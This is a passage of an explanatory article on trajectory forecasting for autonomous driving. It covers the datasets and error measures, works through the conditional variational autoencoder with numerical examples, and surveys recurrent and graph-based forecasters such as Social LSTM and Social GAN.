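# Conditional variational autoencoders and the AgentFormer transformer for multi-agent trajectory forecasting

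## The forecasting problem, the data and the error measures

Trajectory forecasting predicts where moving people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds, given where they have just been. In a self-driving car, perception software reports the positions of nearby road users, a forecaster extends their tracks into the future, and a planner uses those forecasts to look for a path that stays clear of them. Early forecasters ran a simple equation of motion forward, or first picked a manoeuvre such as "turning left" from a fixed list. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) describes these models as needing little computation and easy to interpret, but reliable only over short horizons or for manoeuvres listed by hand. Once large recorded datasets appeared, the field moved to neural networks that learn from them.

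The problem is hard because the same past can lead to several quite different futures, and because the agents (pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles) react to one another. Conditional variational autoencoders (CVAEs) address the first difficulty by sampling a hidden variable at random and turning each sample into a different future. Transformers, networks that let every element of a sequence take information directly from every other, are one way to handle the second. *AgentFormer* (Yuan, Weng and colleagues, 2021) combines a CVAE with a transformer.

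### One crossing, two outcomes

A car travelling at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) is 20 m from a pedestrian crossing, and two pedestrians walking side by side have just reached the kerb. The road is 6 m wide and the crossing is 4 m deep. The next four seconds have two possible outcomes. In the first, the car keeps its speed and the pedestrians wait, so the car's front bumper ends up 10 m past the near edge of the crossing. In the second, the pedestrians cross at 1.5 m/s and reach the far kerb, while the car brakes to a stop 6 m short of the crossing.

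Suppose the past tracks give no hint, so each outcome has probability one half. A model that may output only one position for the car, and whose training penalises squared error, does best with the value c that minimises

½(10 − c)² + ½(−6 − c)²

The expected squared error is lowest at the mean, c = 2, where it is 64 m², compared with 128 m² for a model that predicts either of the real outcomes. The same calculation puts the pedestrians 3 m from the kerb, in the middle of the road. The best single forecast by this criterion therefore has the bumper 2 m into the crossing with two people in front of it, a collision that is not one of the possible outcomes. Using plain distance instead of squared distance helps little, because every point between the two outcomes then has the same expected error as the outcomes themselves, 8 m.

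*Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction* (Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two pedestrians who walk towards each other and may pass on the left or on the right. The average of these two outcomes is a collision.

A forecaster therefore has to output a distribution, or at least several samples from one. The distribution has separate peaks, or modes, and the literature calls such a future multimodal. (The word has a second use in the same field: the title of the nuScenes dataset, described below, calls it "multimodal" because it holds camera, lidar and radar data.)

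### Notation, and marginal against joint forecasts

Yuan and colleagues set the problem up as follows. There are N agents, and N varies from scene to scene. Time 0 is now. The state of agent n at an observed step t, written xₙᵗ, holds its position, its velocity and sometimes its heading. The history X collects the states of all agents over H+1 steps, from t = −H to t = 0. The future Y collects their positions yₙᵗ over T steps, from t = 1 to t = T. Where the data include a map of lanes, kerbs and crossings, I stands for it. The target is the distribution

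p(Y | X, I)

At the crossing, N is 3. With two observations a second, two seconds of history and six of future, X holds 3 × 4 = 12 states and Y holds 3 × 12 = 36 positions. This notation only fits scenes where every agent is present at every step, which is often not the case in real recordings. It also omits the self-driving car's own plan. Yao notes that predicting strictly before planning tends to produce overly cautious driving, because the car's plan changes what others do. Some forecasters accept that plan as an extra input.

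The distribution above is joint, so each sample from it gives a future for every agent in the scene. A marginal forecast gives a separate distribution p(yₙ | X, I) for each agent. It can still use every agent's history as input, but it doesn't specify which futures of different agents occur together.

At the crossing, the car goes or yields with probability ½, and each of the two pedestrians walks or waits with probability ½. These marginals are correct, but sampling from them independently gives eight equally likely combinations, of which only two can occur. In three of the others, the car goes while at least one pedestrian is on the road. In two more, the car yields but the pair splits up, one walking and the other waiting. In the last, the car yields and both pedestrians wait. The marginals can always be computed from the joint distribution by summing over the other agents' actions, but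 they do not determine it.

According to Yao, marginal forecasting is nonetheless more popular, because it takes less computation and is simpler to score. Newer competitions have added joint tasks. In Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge, for instance, entrants receive one second of tracks and predict the joint positions of two interacting agents over the next eight seconds.

### Recurrent networks, graphs and attention

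A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step it computes a new list of numbers, the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the new input, using the same learned weights throughout: hᵗ = f(hᵗ⁻¹, xᵗ). After the last observed step, the hidden state is a fixed-size summary of the whole track. Simple versions train badly on long sequences because the training signal shrinks or explodes as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second store, the cell, and three learned gates. These are sets of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the cell to erase, how much new content to write, and how much to pass on to the hidden state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) merges the two stores and uses two gates. *Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) uses both kinds in one forecaster. An LSTM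 with 32 hidden numbers summarises each agent's track, and a GRU with 128 generates the future step by step. The weakness of this approach is that later steps cannot use any detail of the past that the hidden state did not keep.

Message passing handles the relations between agents using a graph with one node per agent and an edge wherever one agent may influence another. In each round, every node collects a message vector from each neighbour, combines the messages with an operation that works for any number of neighbours in any order, such as a sum, and uses the result to update its own vector. After two rounds, information has travelled two edges. At the crossing, a pedestrian's node would receive one message from the car and one from the companion. Salzmann and colleagues use distance as a stand-in for influence, drawing an edge from agent i to agent j if the two are closer than a perception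 range that depends on agent j's type. The edges have a direction because a driver looks much further ahead than someone on foot, so a distant pedestrian may affect a car that does not yet affect the pedestrian.

Attention, the core operation of the transformer, computes the strength of each connection from the data. Its inputs are tokens, vectors that each stand for some element of the scene, such as one agent at one timestep. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets a weight, and the output for the first token is the weighted sum of all the values:

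Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a range where training works. The softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the car's query has a scaled score of 2 with each of two pedestrians' keys and 0 with a parked van's key. The weights are then about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the car's new vector is almost entirely information about the pedestrians. In self-attention the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence. In cross-attention the queries come from one sequence, such as agents, and the keys and values from another, such as lanes. Most models run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A mask can exclude chosen pairs by setting their weights to zero.

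Attention can be thought of as message passing on a graph where every node connects to every other and the network computes new edge weights for each input. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a crowded scene takes a lot of computation. Attention also ignores order, so shuffling the tokens doesn't change the output each one gets. That suits a set of agents, which has no natural order, but it is wrong for time, so transformers have to add each token's position in the sequence to its vector.

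### Two datasets and their protocols

Most comparisons between CVAE forecasters, recurrent forecasters and AgentFormer use data from two sources. ETH/UCY combines two older pedestrian datasets into one benchmark, and nuScenes comes from self-driving research. The table gives the settings that Yuan and colleagues used.

| | ETH/UCY | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents forecast | pedestrians | vehicles |
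| Sampling rate | 2.5 Hz | 2 Hz |
| Observed history | 8 steps (3.2 s) | 4 steps (2 s) |
| Predicted horizon | 12 steps (4.8 s) | 12 steps (6 s) |
| Map | not used | 11 semantic classes |
| Test data | each of five sets in turn | split from the nuScenes prediction challenge |
| Samples K | 20 | 1, 5 and 10 |

ETH/UCY consists of bird's-eye tracks in metres, in five sets named ETH, Hotel, Univ, Zara1 and Zara2. Salzmann and colleagues count 1,536 different pedestrians in them, including couples walking together and groups that cross, form and break up. The protocol is leave-one-out, which means training on four sets and testing on the fifth, repeated so that each set is the test set once. The main reported error is the unweighted mean of the five test errors, so a small set counts as much as a large one.

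The purpose is to test the model on a place absent from its training data, but the five sets come from only four places. Zara1 and Zara2 show the same street, which makes those two tests easier than the other three. The benchmark is also small compared with Waymo's motion dataset, which has about 576,000 scenes in Yao's listing.

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded *nuScenes* with two cars in Boston, where traffic drives on the right, and Singapore, where it drives on the left. They picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each by hand from 15 hours of driving, favouring dense traffic, rare objects and risky behaviour such as jaywalking. Annotators then boxed and tracked objects of 23 classes. An average annotated frame contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) explain in *nuScenes Revisited* that they sampled frames at only 2 Hz to keep the cameras, which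 run at 12 Hz, well aligned with the lidar, which runs at 20 Hz. Annotators boxed an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it, so a car behind a lorry can be missing from the annotations for a while.

A nuScenes error is hard to interpret without knowing the evaluation protocol. In their own paper, Salzmann and colleagues tested on the official validation scenes, forecast both cars and pedestrians, and reported errors at one to four seconds. The task in the table differs in all three respects, and it covers only vehicles over six seconds.

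Neither benchmark directly measures whether a model correctly predicts how a car and a pedestrian interact, as in the crossing scene. ETH/UCY has no cars, and the nuScenes task does not score predictions for pedestrians.

Even so, both datasets are still used. *Diverse Yet Consistent* (Chu and Zhao, 2026) and *AGMA* (2026) keep the ETH/UCY windows of 3.2 and 4.8 seconds and the leave-one-out test, and *SAIL* (2026) reports results on both datasets.

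### Measuring the error

Two measures dominate. For one agent, with true positions yᵗ and predicted positions ŷᵗ, the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two over the horizon, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷᵗ − yᵗ‖

FDE = ‖ŷᵀ − yᵀ‖

In the second formula, the superscript T is the last timestep. The bars mean Euclidean distance, in metres. Several sources, including Yuan and colleagues and *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023), print a square after the bars. A squared distance would be in square metres, but the tables in this literature are in metres. Salzmann and colleagues define both errors as unsquared distances, and Yao's formulas have no square either. The printed square is probably a notational slip that authors copied from one another.

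These formulas measure the error of one forecast. When a model produces K forecasts, the standard practice, called best of K, is to compute the error of each and keep the smallest. A recording contains only the future that took place, so if a pedestrian walked, a forecast in which she waits may be reasonable and still be metres away from the recording. Best of K does not penalize a model for such forecasts as long as another one is close to the recording.

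Take one pedestrian and, to keep it short, three future steps. She walks straight ahead, through (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), in metres. The model offers K = 3 samples:

| Sample | Predicted positions | Distances (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: waits at the kerb | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| B: walks, drifts sideways | (1, 0), (2, 0.5), (3, 1) | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
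| C: starts late, then hurries | (0.1, 0), (1.1, 0), (2.7, 0) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The best-of-3 ADE is 0.5 m and the best-of-3 FDE is 0.3 m. The first comes from sample B and the second from sample C, because the formulas take each minimum separately. The pair "0.5/0.3" that would appear in a results table describes no single trajectory that the model produced. (With the stray square, B's average would have been about 0.42 square metres.)

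An extra sample can only lower the minimum error or leave it unchanged, so errors at K = 5 and K = 20 are not comparable. The measure also ignores how much probability the model assigned to its best sample. The Stanford AI Lab, in an explainer on forecasting methods, objects that picking the best sample requires knowledge of the future, which a car on the road does not have, and that two models can score alike even when one scatters its samples far more widely. Mohamed and colleagues also object that the measure depends only on the sample nearest the truth and ignores the rest of the distribution. The Stanford group's alternative is to draw about a thousand samples, fit a smooth probability density to them at each timestep, and report how probable the true position was under that density. This penalizes a model for scattering its samples, but most papers still use best of K as their main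 measure.

The best sample is also chosen separately for each agent, which can hide errors in the joint prediction. Suppose a model produces two joint samples for the crossing. In the first, everyone goes and the car hits the pedestrians. In the second, everyone waits. In the recording, the pedestrians cross while the car yields. Best of 2 takes the pedestrians from the first sample and the car from the second, so the error is zero even though both predicted scenes were wrong. Weng and colleagues call this mixing and matching, and they argue for scoring one sample for the whole scene, using joint versions of the two errors that they name JADE and JFDE.

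## How a conditional variational autoencoder represents several possible futures

A network trained on squared error produces a single forecast, which at the crossing was the average of two outcomes. A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) avoids this by giving the network one more input, a latent code z. With the history fixed, changing z changes the predicted future. If one value of z gives "the car goes" and another gives "the car yields", the network doesn't have to output the average. *PRISM* (2026), which applies a CVAE to motion planning for self-driving cars, lists driver intentions and hidden road users among the unobserved factors that shape a vehicle's path. Recordings contain no labels for such factors, so the network has to learn what each code means during training.

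### The probability of a future as a sum over codes

Let x stand for everything the model receives (the history and any map) and y for the future that actually followed. The model produces a future in two stages. It draws z from the prior, p(z | x), and then draws y from the decoder's distribution, p(y | x, z). Several codes may lead to the same future, so the probability of y adds up the contributions of all of them:

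p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

If z is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. Neural networks compute both factors, and training adjusts their weights to give the recorded futures a high log-probability.

If the code has 25 possible values, a computer can evaluate the sum exactly by running the decoder 25 times per example. With a code made of 20 continuous numbers, it has to estimate the result, most directly by drawing many codes from the prior and averaging p(y | x, z) over them. Nearly all of those draws contribute almost nothing, as Walker, Doersch and colleagues (2016) point out in *An Uncertain Future*, which forecasts one second of motion for every pixel of a still image. If the recorded pedestrian turned left, each code that decodes into a right turn or a stop adds roughly zero to the average but still requires a run of the decoder.

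Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015) measured the effect of wasted draws from the prior in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*. Their network was given part of an image of a handwritten digit and predicted the rest. They estimated its log-likelihood twice, once with 10,000 draws per image from the prior and once with 100 draws from a distribution that was also conditioned on the correct completion. With a quarter of the digit visible, the negative log-likelihood was 68.4 by the first method and 63.9 by the second. Both estimates are for the same trained model, and too few useful draws tend to make a model look worse than it is, so even 10,000 draws from the prior were not enough.

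### The posterior and the evidence lower bound

The remedy is importance sampling, which means drawing from a more useful distribution and correcting for the change. Call that distribution q(z | x, y). Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q leaves the total unchanged and turns it into an average over draws from q:

p(y | x) = E_q [ p(y | x, z) p(z | x) / q(z | x, y) ]

The true future is available during training, so q may depend on it. The ideal q is the exact posterior p(z | x, y), the distribution of codes that could have produced this future. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets then equals p(y | x) for every z, so a single draw gives the exact answer. But computing this posterior requires p(y | x), so a CVAE trains a network to approximate the posterior. This is called amortised inference because the same weights produce q for every example, without a separate optimisation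 for each.

The next step takes logarithms. The logarithm curves downwards, so the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q [ log p(y | x, z) + log p(z | x) − log q(z | x, y) ]

The last two terms, averaged over q, are minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and the prior:

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q [ log p(y | x, z) ] − KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x) )

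The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and the training loss is its negative. The reconstruction term is high when codes drawn from q decode into trajectories close to the recorded future. The KL term is zero when q equals the prior and positive otherwise.

In their supplement, Sohn and colleagues show that the difference between log p(y | x) and the ELBO equals KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x, y) ), the divergence of the approximate posterior from the exact one. Raising the ELBO therefore makes the recorded future more probable, moves q closer to the exact posterior, or does both.

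Without the KL term, the posterior network could copy the future into z and the decoder could copy it out again. Walker and colleagues note the obvious objection that the model is cheating during training. The KL term penalizes this copying by measuring, in nats (natural-log units), how much q reveals about the future beyond what the prior already supplies from the history.

### The two-mode example in numbers

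A pedestrian approaches an obstacle and passes it at a lateral offset y of −1 m or +1 m, each with probability one half. The history gives no hint. Take first a model with no latent code that outputs one Gaussian. The best fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the log-density of either outcome is

−½ ln(2π) − ln 1 − ½ · 1² = −0.92 − 0 − 0.5 = −1.42

The most probable offset under this model is 0, which is the obstacle.

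Now give the model a code with two values, A and B, each with prior probability ½. The decoder outputs a Gaussian with mean −1 for A and +1 for B, with standard deviation 0.1 in both cases. Suppose the recording shows +1. The posterior network sees this and puts all its probability on B. The reconstruction term is

−½ ln(2π) − ln 0.1 − 0 = −0.92 + 2.30 = 1.38

The reconstruction term, 1.38, is positive because a narrow density can exceed 1. The KL term is 1 · ln(1 / ½) = ln 2 = 0.69, the information in nats needed to tell the decoder which of two equally likely outcomes occurred. The ELBO is 1.38 − 0.69 = 0.69, and by symmetry it is the same for the outcome −1.

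With only two codes, we can calculate the probability density of the recorded future exactly by summing over them. Code B contributes ½ × 3.99. Code A contributes about e⁻²⁰⁰ times as much, because +1 lies 20 standard deviations from code A's mean. The total is 1.99, about eight times the density under the single Gaussian. Its logarithm is 0.69, and the bound equals this value because q matches the exact posterior.

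If q did not depend on the future and equaled the prior, the KL term would be zero, but half of the draws would give the wrong code, and each wrong draw would have a reconstruction log-likelihood 200 nats lower. The ELBO would then be −98.6, even though the model's true log-likelihood would still be 0.69.

### What each network receives

The networks have different inputs in training and at test time. *Stepwise Goal-Driven Networks for Trajectory Prediction* (2021) follows the usual arrangement:

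| Network | In training | At test time |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | history | history |
| Posterior | history and true future | absent |
| Decoder | history, and a code drawn from the posterior | history, and a code drawn from the prior |

The posterior network (many papers call it the recognition network or encoder) is used only to train the prior network and the decoder. During training, the decoder receives no codes from the prior network, whose output enters the loss only through the KL term. The prior network therefore learns which futures are likely only through that term.

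In the two-mode example, suppose the prior wrongly gives B a probability of 0.9. The reconstruction term stays at 1.38, because the posterior still assigns the right code every time. The average KL term rises from 0.69 to 1.20, so the ELBO drops to 0.18. At test time, nine out of ten sampled trajectories would pass on the same side.

### From images to road users

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, which has no input x. One network encodes a data item into a distribution over z, another decodes z back into the item, and the loss is the negative ELBO with a fixed prior. They tested it on images of handwritten digits and faces. Sohn and colleagues added the input x and let the prior depend on it. They used the model to complete partial images of digits, outline birds in photographs, and label hair, skin and clothes in pictures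 of faces.

*DESIRE* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2017) applied the CVAE to the trajectories of road users. It forecasts the next four seconds from up to two seconds of history. One GRU summarises the agent's past, and a second, used only in training, summarises its true future. Further layers compute the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian variable z from the two summaries. The prior over z is a standard normal distribution regardless of the history, a simplification that Sohn and colleagues had also mentioned. The network combines z with the history by converting z into weights that sum to 1 and multiplying the summary of the past by them, element by element. A third GRU then generates the future trajectory.

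The model draws z independently for each agent, so this stage gives marginal forecasts. A second stage accounts for interactions by scoring the samples and shifting them.

On KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car, a recurrent network with a single output was off by 3.86 m after four seconds. One random sample from the CVAE was off by 6.16 m, worse than linear extrapolation at 5.62 m, but the closest of five CVAE samples was off by 3.07 m. The larger error of a single random sample is expected, because it represents only one possible outcome, while the recurrent network is trained directly on distance.

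Comparing the closest of five samples with a single prediction also favours the CVAE, yet the CVAE did not always do better. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, aerial video of a university campus, its closest sample was off by 9.65 pixels, while the recurrent network's prediction was off by 9.54. Lee and colleagues write that the CVAE overtakes the recurrent network on both datasets at about five samples, but their table shows this only on KITTI. Adding the second stage, which scores and refines the samples, reduced the error of the closest of five to 2.06 m on KITTI and 5.33 pixels on the Stanford dataset, so much of the system's advantage came from that stage.

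### Discrete and Gaussian codes

*Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (Schmerling, Leung and colleagues, 2017) uses discrete codes, whereas DESIRE uses continuous ones. Its z consists of several independent variables with a few possible values each, so N variables with K values give Kᴺ codes. The forecast is a mixture with one component per code, and the sum over codes can be computed exactly when there are few of them. Schmerling, Leung and colleagues recorded 1,105 trials in a driving simulator in which two people had to swap lanes within 135 metres without talking.

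People can often interpret discrete codes. In the lane-swapping model, different codes came to represent different responses, such as speeding up or slowing down. Ivanovic and colleagues advise starting with more codes than seem necessary, because training gives the redundant ones very low probability. They use 25, but only a few have significant probability at any one time, such as those for going straight, turning left, turning right and stopping. An analysis they cite found direct evidence for only 2 to 12 of the codes in Trajectron++, and removing the rest did no harm. Ivanovic and colleagues also warn that a code is not guaranteed to have a meaning that a person would recognise.

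The drawback is that a 25-valued code with a uniform prior can give the decoder at most ln 25 = 3.2 nats of information about the future. If one code has to cover a whole scene in which four agents have three options each, there are already 81 combinations. Small variations also use up codes. Schmerling and colleagues explain that a simple mixture would need separate components for a driver who brakes at the third step and one who brakes at the fourth. They leave timing to an autoregressive decoder, which draws each action given the ones before it, so z only has to select the broad manoeuvre.

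Gaussian codes have no fixed list of values, but they raise two technical problems, and Kingma and Welling solved both. The first is that training needs gradients with respect to the mean μ and standard deviation σ that the posterior network outputs, and a random draw has no useful derivative. The reparameterisation trick writes the draw as

z = μ + σ · ε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution

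The randomness now comes from an outside input, so z is a differentiable function of μ and σ. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per example was enough with batches of 100. The trick requires z to vary smoothly, so it does not apply directly to a categorical latent code.

The second problem is the KL term, which for Gaussians has a closed form. If the posterior has mean μ_q and standard deviation σ_q in some dimension of z, and the prior has μ_p and σ_p, that dimension contributes

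ln(σ_p / σ_q) + (σ_q² + (μ_q − μ_p)²) / (2σ_p²) − ½

The contributions add up over the dimensions. With a standard normal prior, each one simplifies to ½(μ_q² + σ_q² − 1 − ln σ_q²).

A Gaussian code can also represent the two-mode example. Let z have a standard normal prior, and let the decoder output +1 for positive z and −1 for negative z, again with standard deviation 0.1. Half of the prior probability lies on each side of zero, so the exact log-likelihood is still 0.69. For a recording of +1, the exact posterior is the positive half of the prior, rescaled to integrate to 1, which is not a Gaussian. The best Gaussian approximation has a mean of about 0.96 and a standard deviation of about 0.28, narrow enough to stay almost entirely above zero. Its reconstruction term is 1.32 and its KL term is 1.27, which gives an ELBO of 0.05. The model fits the data as well as the discrete one, but its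 ELBO, the training objective, is 0.64 nats lower.

The sharp switch at z = 0 is also an idealisation. Neural networks of this kind are continuous functions, so a real decoder has a transition zone where codes decode into futures between the two modes, such as walking into the obstacle. A discrete code avoids this problem because it has no in-between values.

Ivanovic and colleagues report that discrete codes worked better in their own forecasters. Gaussian codes remain common elsewhere, including in AgentFormer and in Liu and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE*. *Conditional Unscented Autoencoders for Trajectory Prediction* (Janjoš, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compromises by replacing the single Gaussian over z with a mixture of several.

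### The weight on the KL term

The derivation gives the reconstruction and KL terms equal weight, but many implementations multiply the KL term by a factor β. Examples are *The Trajectron* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2018), the predecessor of Trajectron++; *LAP* (2025), which compresses trajectories into codes for a driving planner; and *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), which models drivers' actions. A β below 1 reduces the penalty on information in z, so reconstructions become sharper, but the posterior may move far from the prior and the objective may no longer be a lower bound on the log-likelihood. A β above 1 increases the penalty, and the objective is still a lower bound, though a looser one.

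In the two-mode example with discrete codes, the weighted objective is 1.38 − 0.69β. A decoder that ignores z and outputs the single wide Gaussian scores −1.42 at any β, because its KL term is zero. Once β exceeds about 4, this decoder scores higher, and the model goes back to centering its prediction on the obstacle. This is one way posterior collapse can happen, the failure in which z carries no information.

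The critical value of β depends on the form of the reconstruction term. Many forecasters use the squared error in place of a log-density. Squared error plus β times the KL term is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the unweighted loss with a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance β/2. With positions in metres, β = 1 amounts to assuming a standard deviation of 0.71 m in each coordinate. In the example, ignoring z now adds 1 to the loss and using it adds 0.69β, so the model stops using z at β = 1.4 instead of 4. Averaging the error over twelve future steps instead of summing it has the same effect as multiplying β by twelve. The β values in different papers are therefore comparable only if the rest of the loss matches.

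Some models change the weight during training. Liu and Olaverri-Monreal start it at zero and raise it by 2 × 10⁻⁵ per epoch (one pass through the training data), so it reaches 0.005 after 250 epochs. The network first learns to reconstruct, and training constrains z more strongly as the weight rises.

### Training on posterior samples, testing on prior samples

The decoder trains only on codes from the posterior but receives codes only from the prior at test time. Sohn and colleagues observe that the training task of reconstructing a future the posterior network has already seen is easier than prediction. A low reconstruction error therefore does not show that the forecasts will be good.

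A conditional variational autoencoder can reconstruct training futures accurately and still generate poor ones at test time. As an extreme example, suppose a Gaussian posterior places its codes at z = +5 for one outcome and z = −5 for the other, with standard deviation 0.1. The decoder separates the two outcomes perfectly. But the prior is a standard normal, so nearly all test-time codes fall between −3 and +3, where the decoder has had no training and could output anything. The KL term for the posterior codes is 14.3 nats, which is large enough to rule out this arrangement at β = 1 but adds only 0.07 to the loss at β = 0.005.

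Sohn and colleagues tried to close the gap by raising the weight on the KL term, but found this ineffective. They instead dropped the posterior and drew z from the prior in training as well, so that both phases used the same codes. In the two-mode example this would fail, because each code would be paired with both outcomes equally often. The best decoder for either code would then be the wide Gaussian, and the score would return to −1.42. In the digit experiment, with a quarter of the image visible, the network trained on prior samples likewise did no better than a network with no latent code. Both had a negative log-likelihood of 99.8, against 63.9 for the CVAE.

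However, the network trained on prior samples was slightly more accurate than the CVAE at outlining birds, with an overlap score of 85.4 against 84.5. Each photograph in that task has one right answer, and the score measures how good a single guess is. Forecasting needs a distribution over possible futures, which is a reason to train with the posterior despite its mismatch with the prior used for prediction.

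Even with a perfect prior, a forecaster that draws a limited number of random samples can miss a mode. A future with a probability of 5% is absent from 20 independent draws 36% of the time. Janjoš and colleagues call random sampling potentially dangerous for this application and instead choose the codes deterministically from the learned distribution. With this and their other changes, they improved on the best earlier results on INTERACTION, a driving dataset.

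### Coverage of modes, compared with adversarial training

When these forecasters appeared, the main alternative to the CVAE was the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network turns the history and some random noise into a future. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to tell generated futures from recorded ones, while the generator is trained to produce futures that the discriminator mistakes for recorded ones. Ivanovic and colleagues argue against using GANs for safety-critical forecasting because GANs often suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the possible outcomes. Training the two networks against each other is also unstable. A CVAE maximises a bound on the likelihood of every training example, so each recorded outcome contributes to training.

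In the two-mode example, a model that only ever predicts +1, with standard deviation 0.1, has a log-likelihood of 1.38 on half of the examples and −198.6 on the other half, an average of −98.6. Likelihood training therefore penalises the missing mode heavily.

In the original form of adversarial training, with an ideal discriminator, the generator instead minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between generated and recorded data. This divergence is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and it is 0.22 for this collapsed model. The penalty for leaving out half of all futures is therefore mild, and a real discriminator may fail to impose it.

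Likelihood training has the opposite weakness. It penalises a model severely for giving a recorded outcome almost no probability, but much less for spreading probability over places where nobody goes. The single wide Gaussian scores −1.42, far better than the collapsed model's −98.6, although its most likely predicted position is at the obstacle. A CVAE whose codes carry too little information tends towards that kind of forecast. Ivanovic and colleagues therefore claim only that CVAEs are less prone to mode collapse than GANs. They support this by comparing Trajectron++ with two GAN forecasters on ETH/UCY, but the models also differ in how they represent agents and motion, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training objective.

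According to the Stanford AI Lab, a GAN produces only samples, so even the mean and variance of its forecast must be estimated by repeated sampling. A CVAE with discrete codes and a suitable decoder gives the distribution as a formula, and a planner can use its parameters directly.

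## Recurrent and graph-based forecasters

A CVAE's decoder works from a latent code and a summary of the observed scene. The summary has to describe how each agent has been moving and how the agents affect one another. Before AgentFormer, most forecasters used a recurrent network to model each agent's motion over time and a separate pooling or graph component to combine information across agents. Yuan and colleagues sort these models by which component runs first. They argue that both orders lose information, because the second component can only use what the first one kept.

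Suppose one pedestrian at the crossing slowed down 1.5 seconds ago and the car began to brake half a second later. A model that summarises each track first must compress the two events into separate fixed-size vectors before it can compare them. If a model instead combines agents first, one timestep at a time, it never compares the two moments directly, so a recurrent network has to retain information about the pedestrian's slowing until the car brakes.

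### Social LSTM and Social GAN

Alahi, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Social LSTM*, gave every pedestrian an LSTM with 128 hidden numbers, using the same weights for everyone. An LSTM on its own has no access to other people's tracks, so they connected neighbouring ones through a grid. At every step, the model centres a square grid on person i and adds each neighbour's previous hidden state to the cell where that neighbour stands:

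Hᵢᵗ(m, n) = Σⱼ 1ₘₙ[xⱼᵗ − xᵢᵗ, yⱼᵗ − yᵢᵗ] hⱼᵗ⁻¹

The factor 1ₘₙ is 1 if the neighbour's offset falls in cell (m, n) and 0 otherwise. A small network layer compresses the grid, and person i's LSTM takes the result as input along with i's own coordinates. The LSTM outputs a Gaussian distribution over i's next position. After the last observation, the model uses its own predicted positions as input.

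Each step first pools the neighbours' hidden states, which already summarise their motion, and then applies a recurrent update. Pooling sums the states of neighbours in the same grid cell, and anyone beyond the edge of the grid has no direct effect. The pooled states are also one step old. A step in these datasets lasts 0.4 seconds, about one stride, and *SR LSTM* (2019) points out that a person's intention can change in that time.

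The evidence that this pooling helped is mixed. Alahi and colleagues reported an average displacement error of 0.27 m over the five ETH/UCY sets, against 0.44 m for the same LSTMs without pooling. A simpler version that pooled only the neighbours' positions, not their hidden states, reached 0.28 m, so nearly all of the gain came from the positions. Two years later, a paper by a team including three of the same authors reported 0.72 m with pooling and 0.70 m without it. Salzmann and colleagues noticed the contradiction and used the later figures in their comparison.

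*Social GAN* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) introduced a forecaster with adversarial training. An LSTM with a 16-dimensional hidden state encodes each person's whole observed track, and a pooling module combines information across people only after the last observation. For person i, the module takes each other person's final hidden state, attaches that person's position relative to i, and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. It then takes the maximum of each element across all the people. A decoder LSTM starts from this pooled vector, i's own hidden state and random noise, and generates the future track.

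Social GAN pools without a grid, so distant people can also influence the prediction. Pooling once instead of at every step also made it 16 times faster than Social LSTM. But taking the maximum of each vector component discards a lot of information about individual neighbours. If two neighbours have the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the pooled vector is (0.9, 0.8), which describes neither of them. A third neighbour with (0.5, 0.5) would leave it unchanged.

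Gupta and colleagues also tested this module. They trained one version with pooling and one without, both using their variety loss, which penalises only the best of several samples. Scored on the closest of 20 forecasts at the 4.8-second horizon, the average error was 0.61 m with pooling and 0.58 m without it. They report better collision avoidance than earlier models, which displacement error does not measure. Neither pooling scheme shows a reliable benefit in accuracy.

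### Graph attention

Graph attention replaces the fixed pooling rule with a learned weight for each pair of agents. Kosaraju, Sadeghian and colleagues (2019) use it in *Social-BiGAT*, where an LSTM again summarises each pedestrian first, and several attention layers then run over a graph that connects everyone in the scene. They object that max-pooling gives every pedestrian the same joint vector. Social GAN's vector does differ between people because it uses relative positions, but taking the maximum still mixes the neighbours together. Kosaraju and colleagues also reject sorting neighbours by distance, because it requires a maximum number of people and assumes that the nearest ones matter most.

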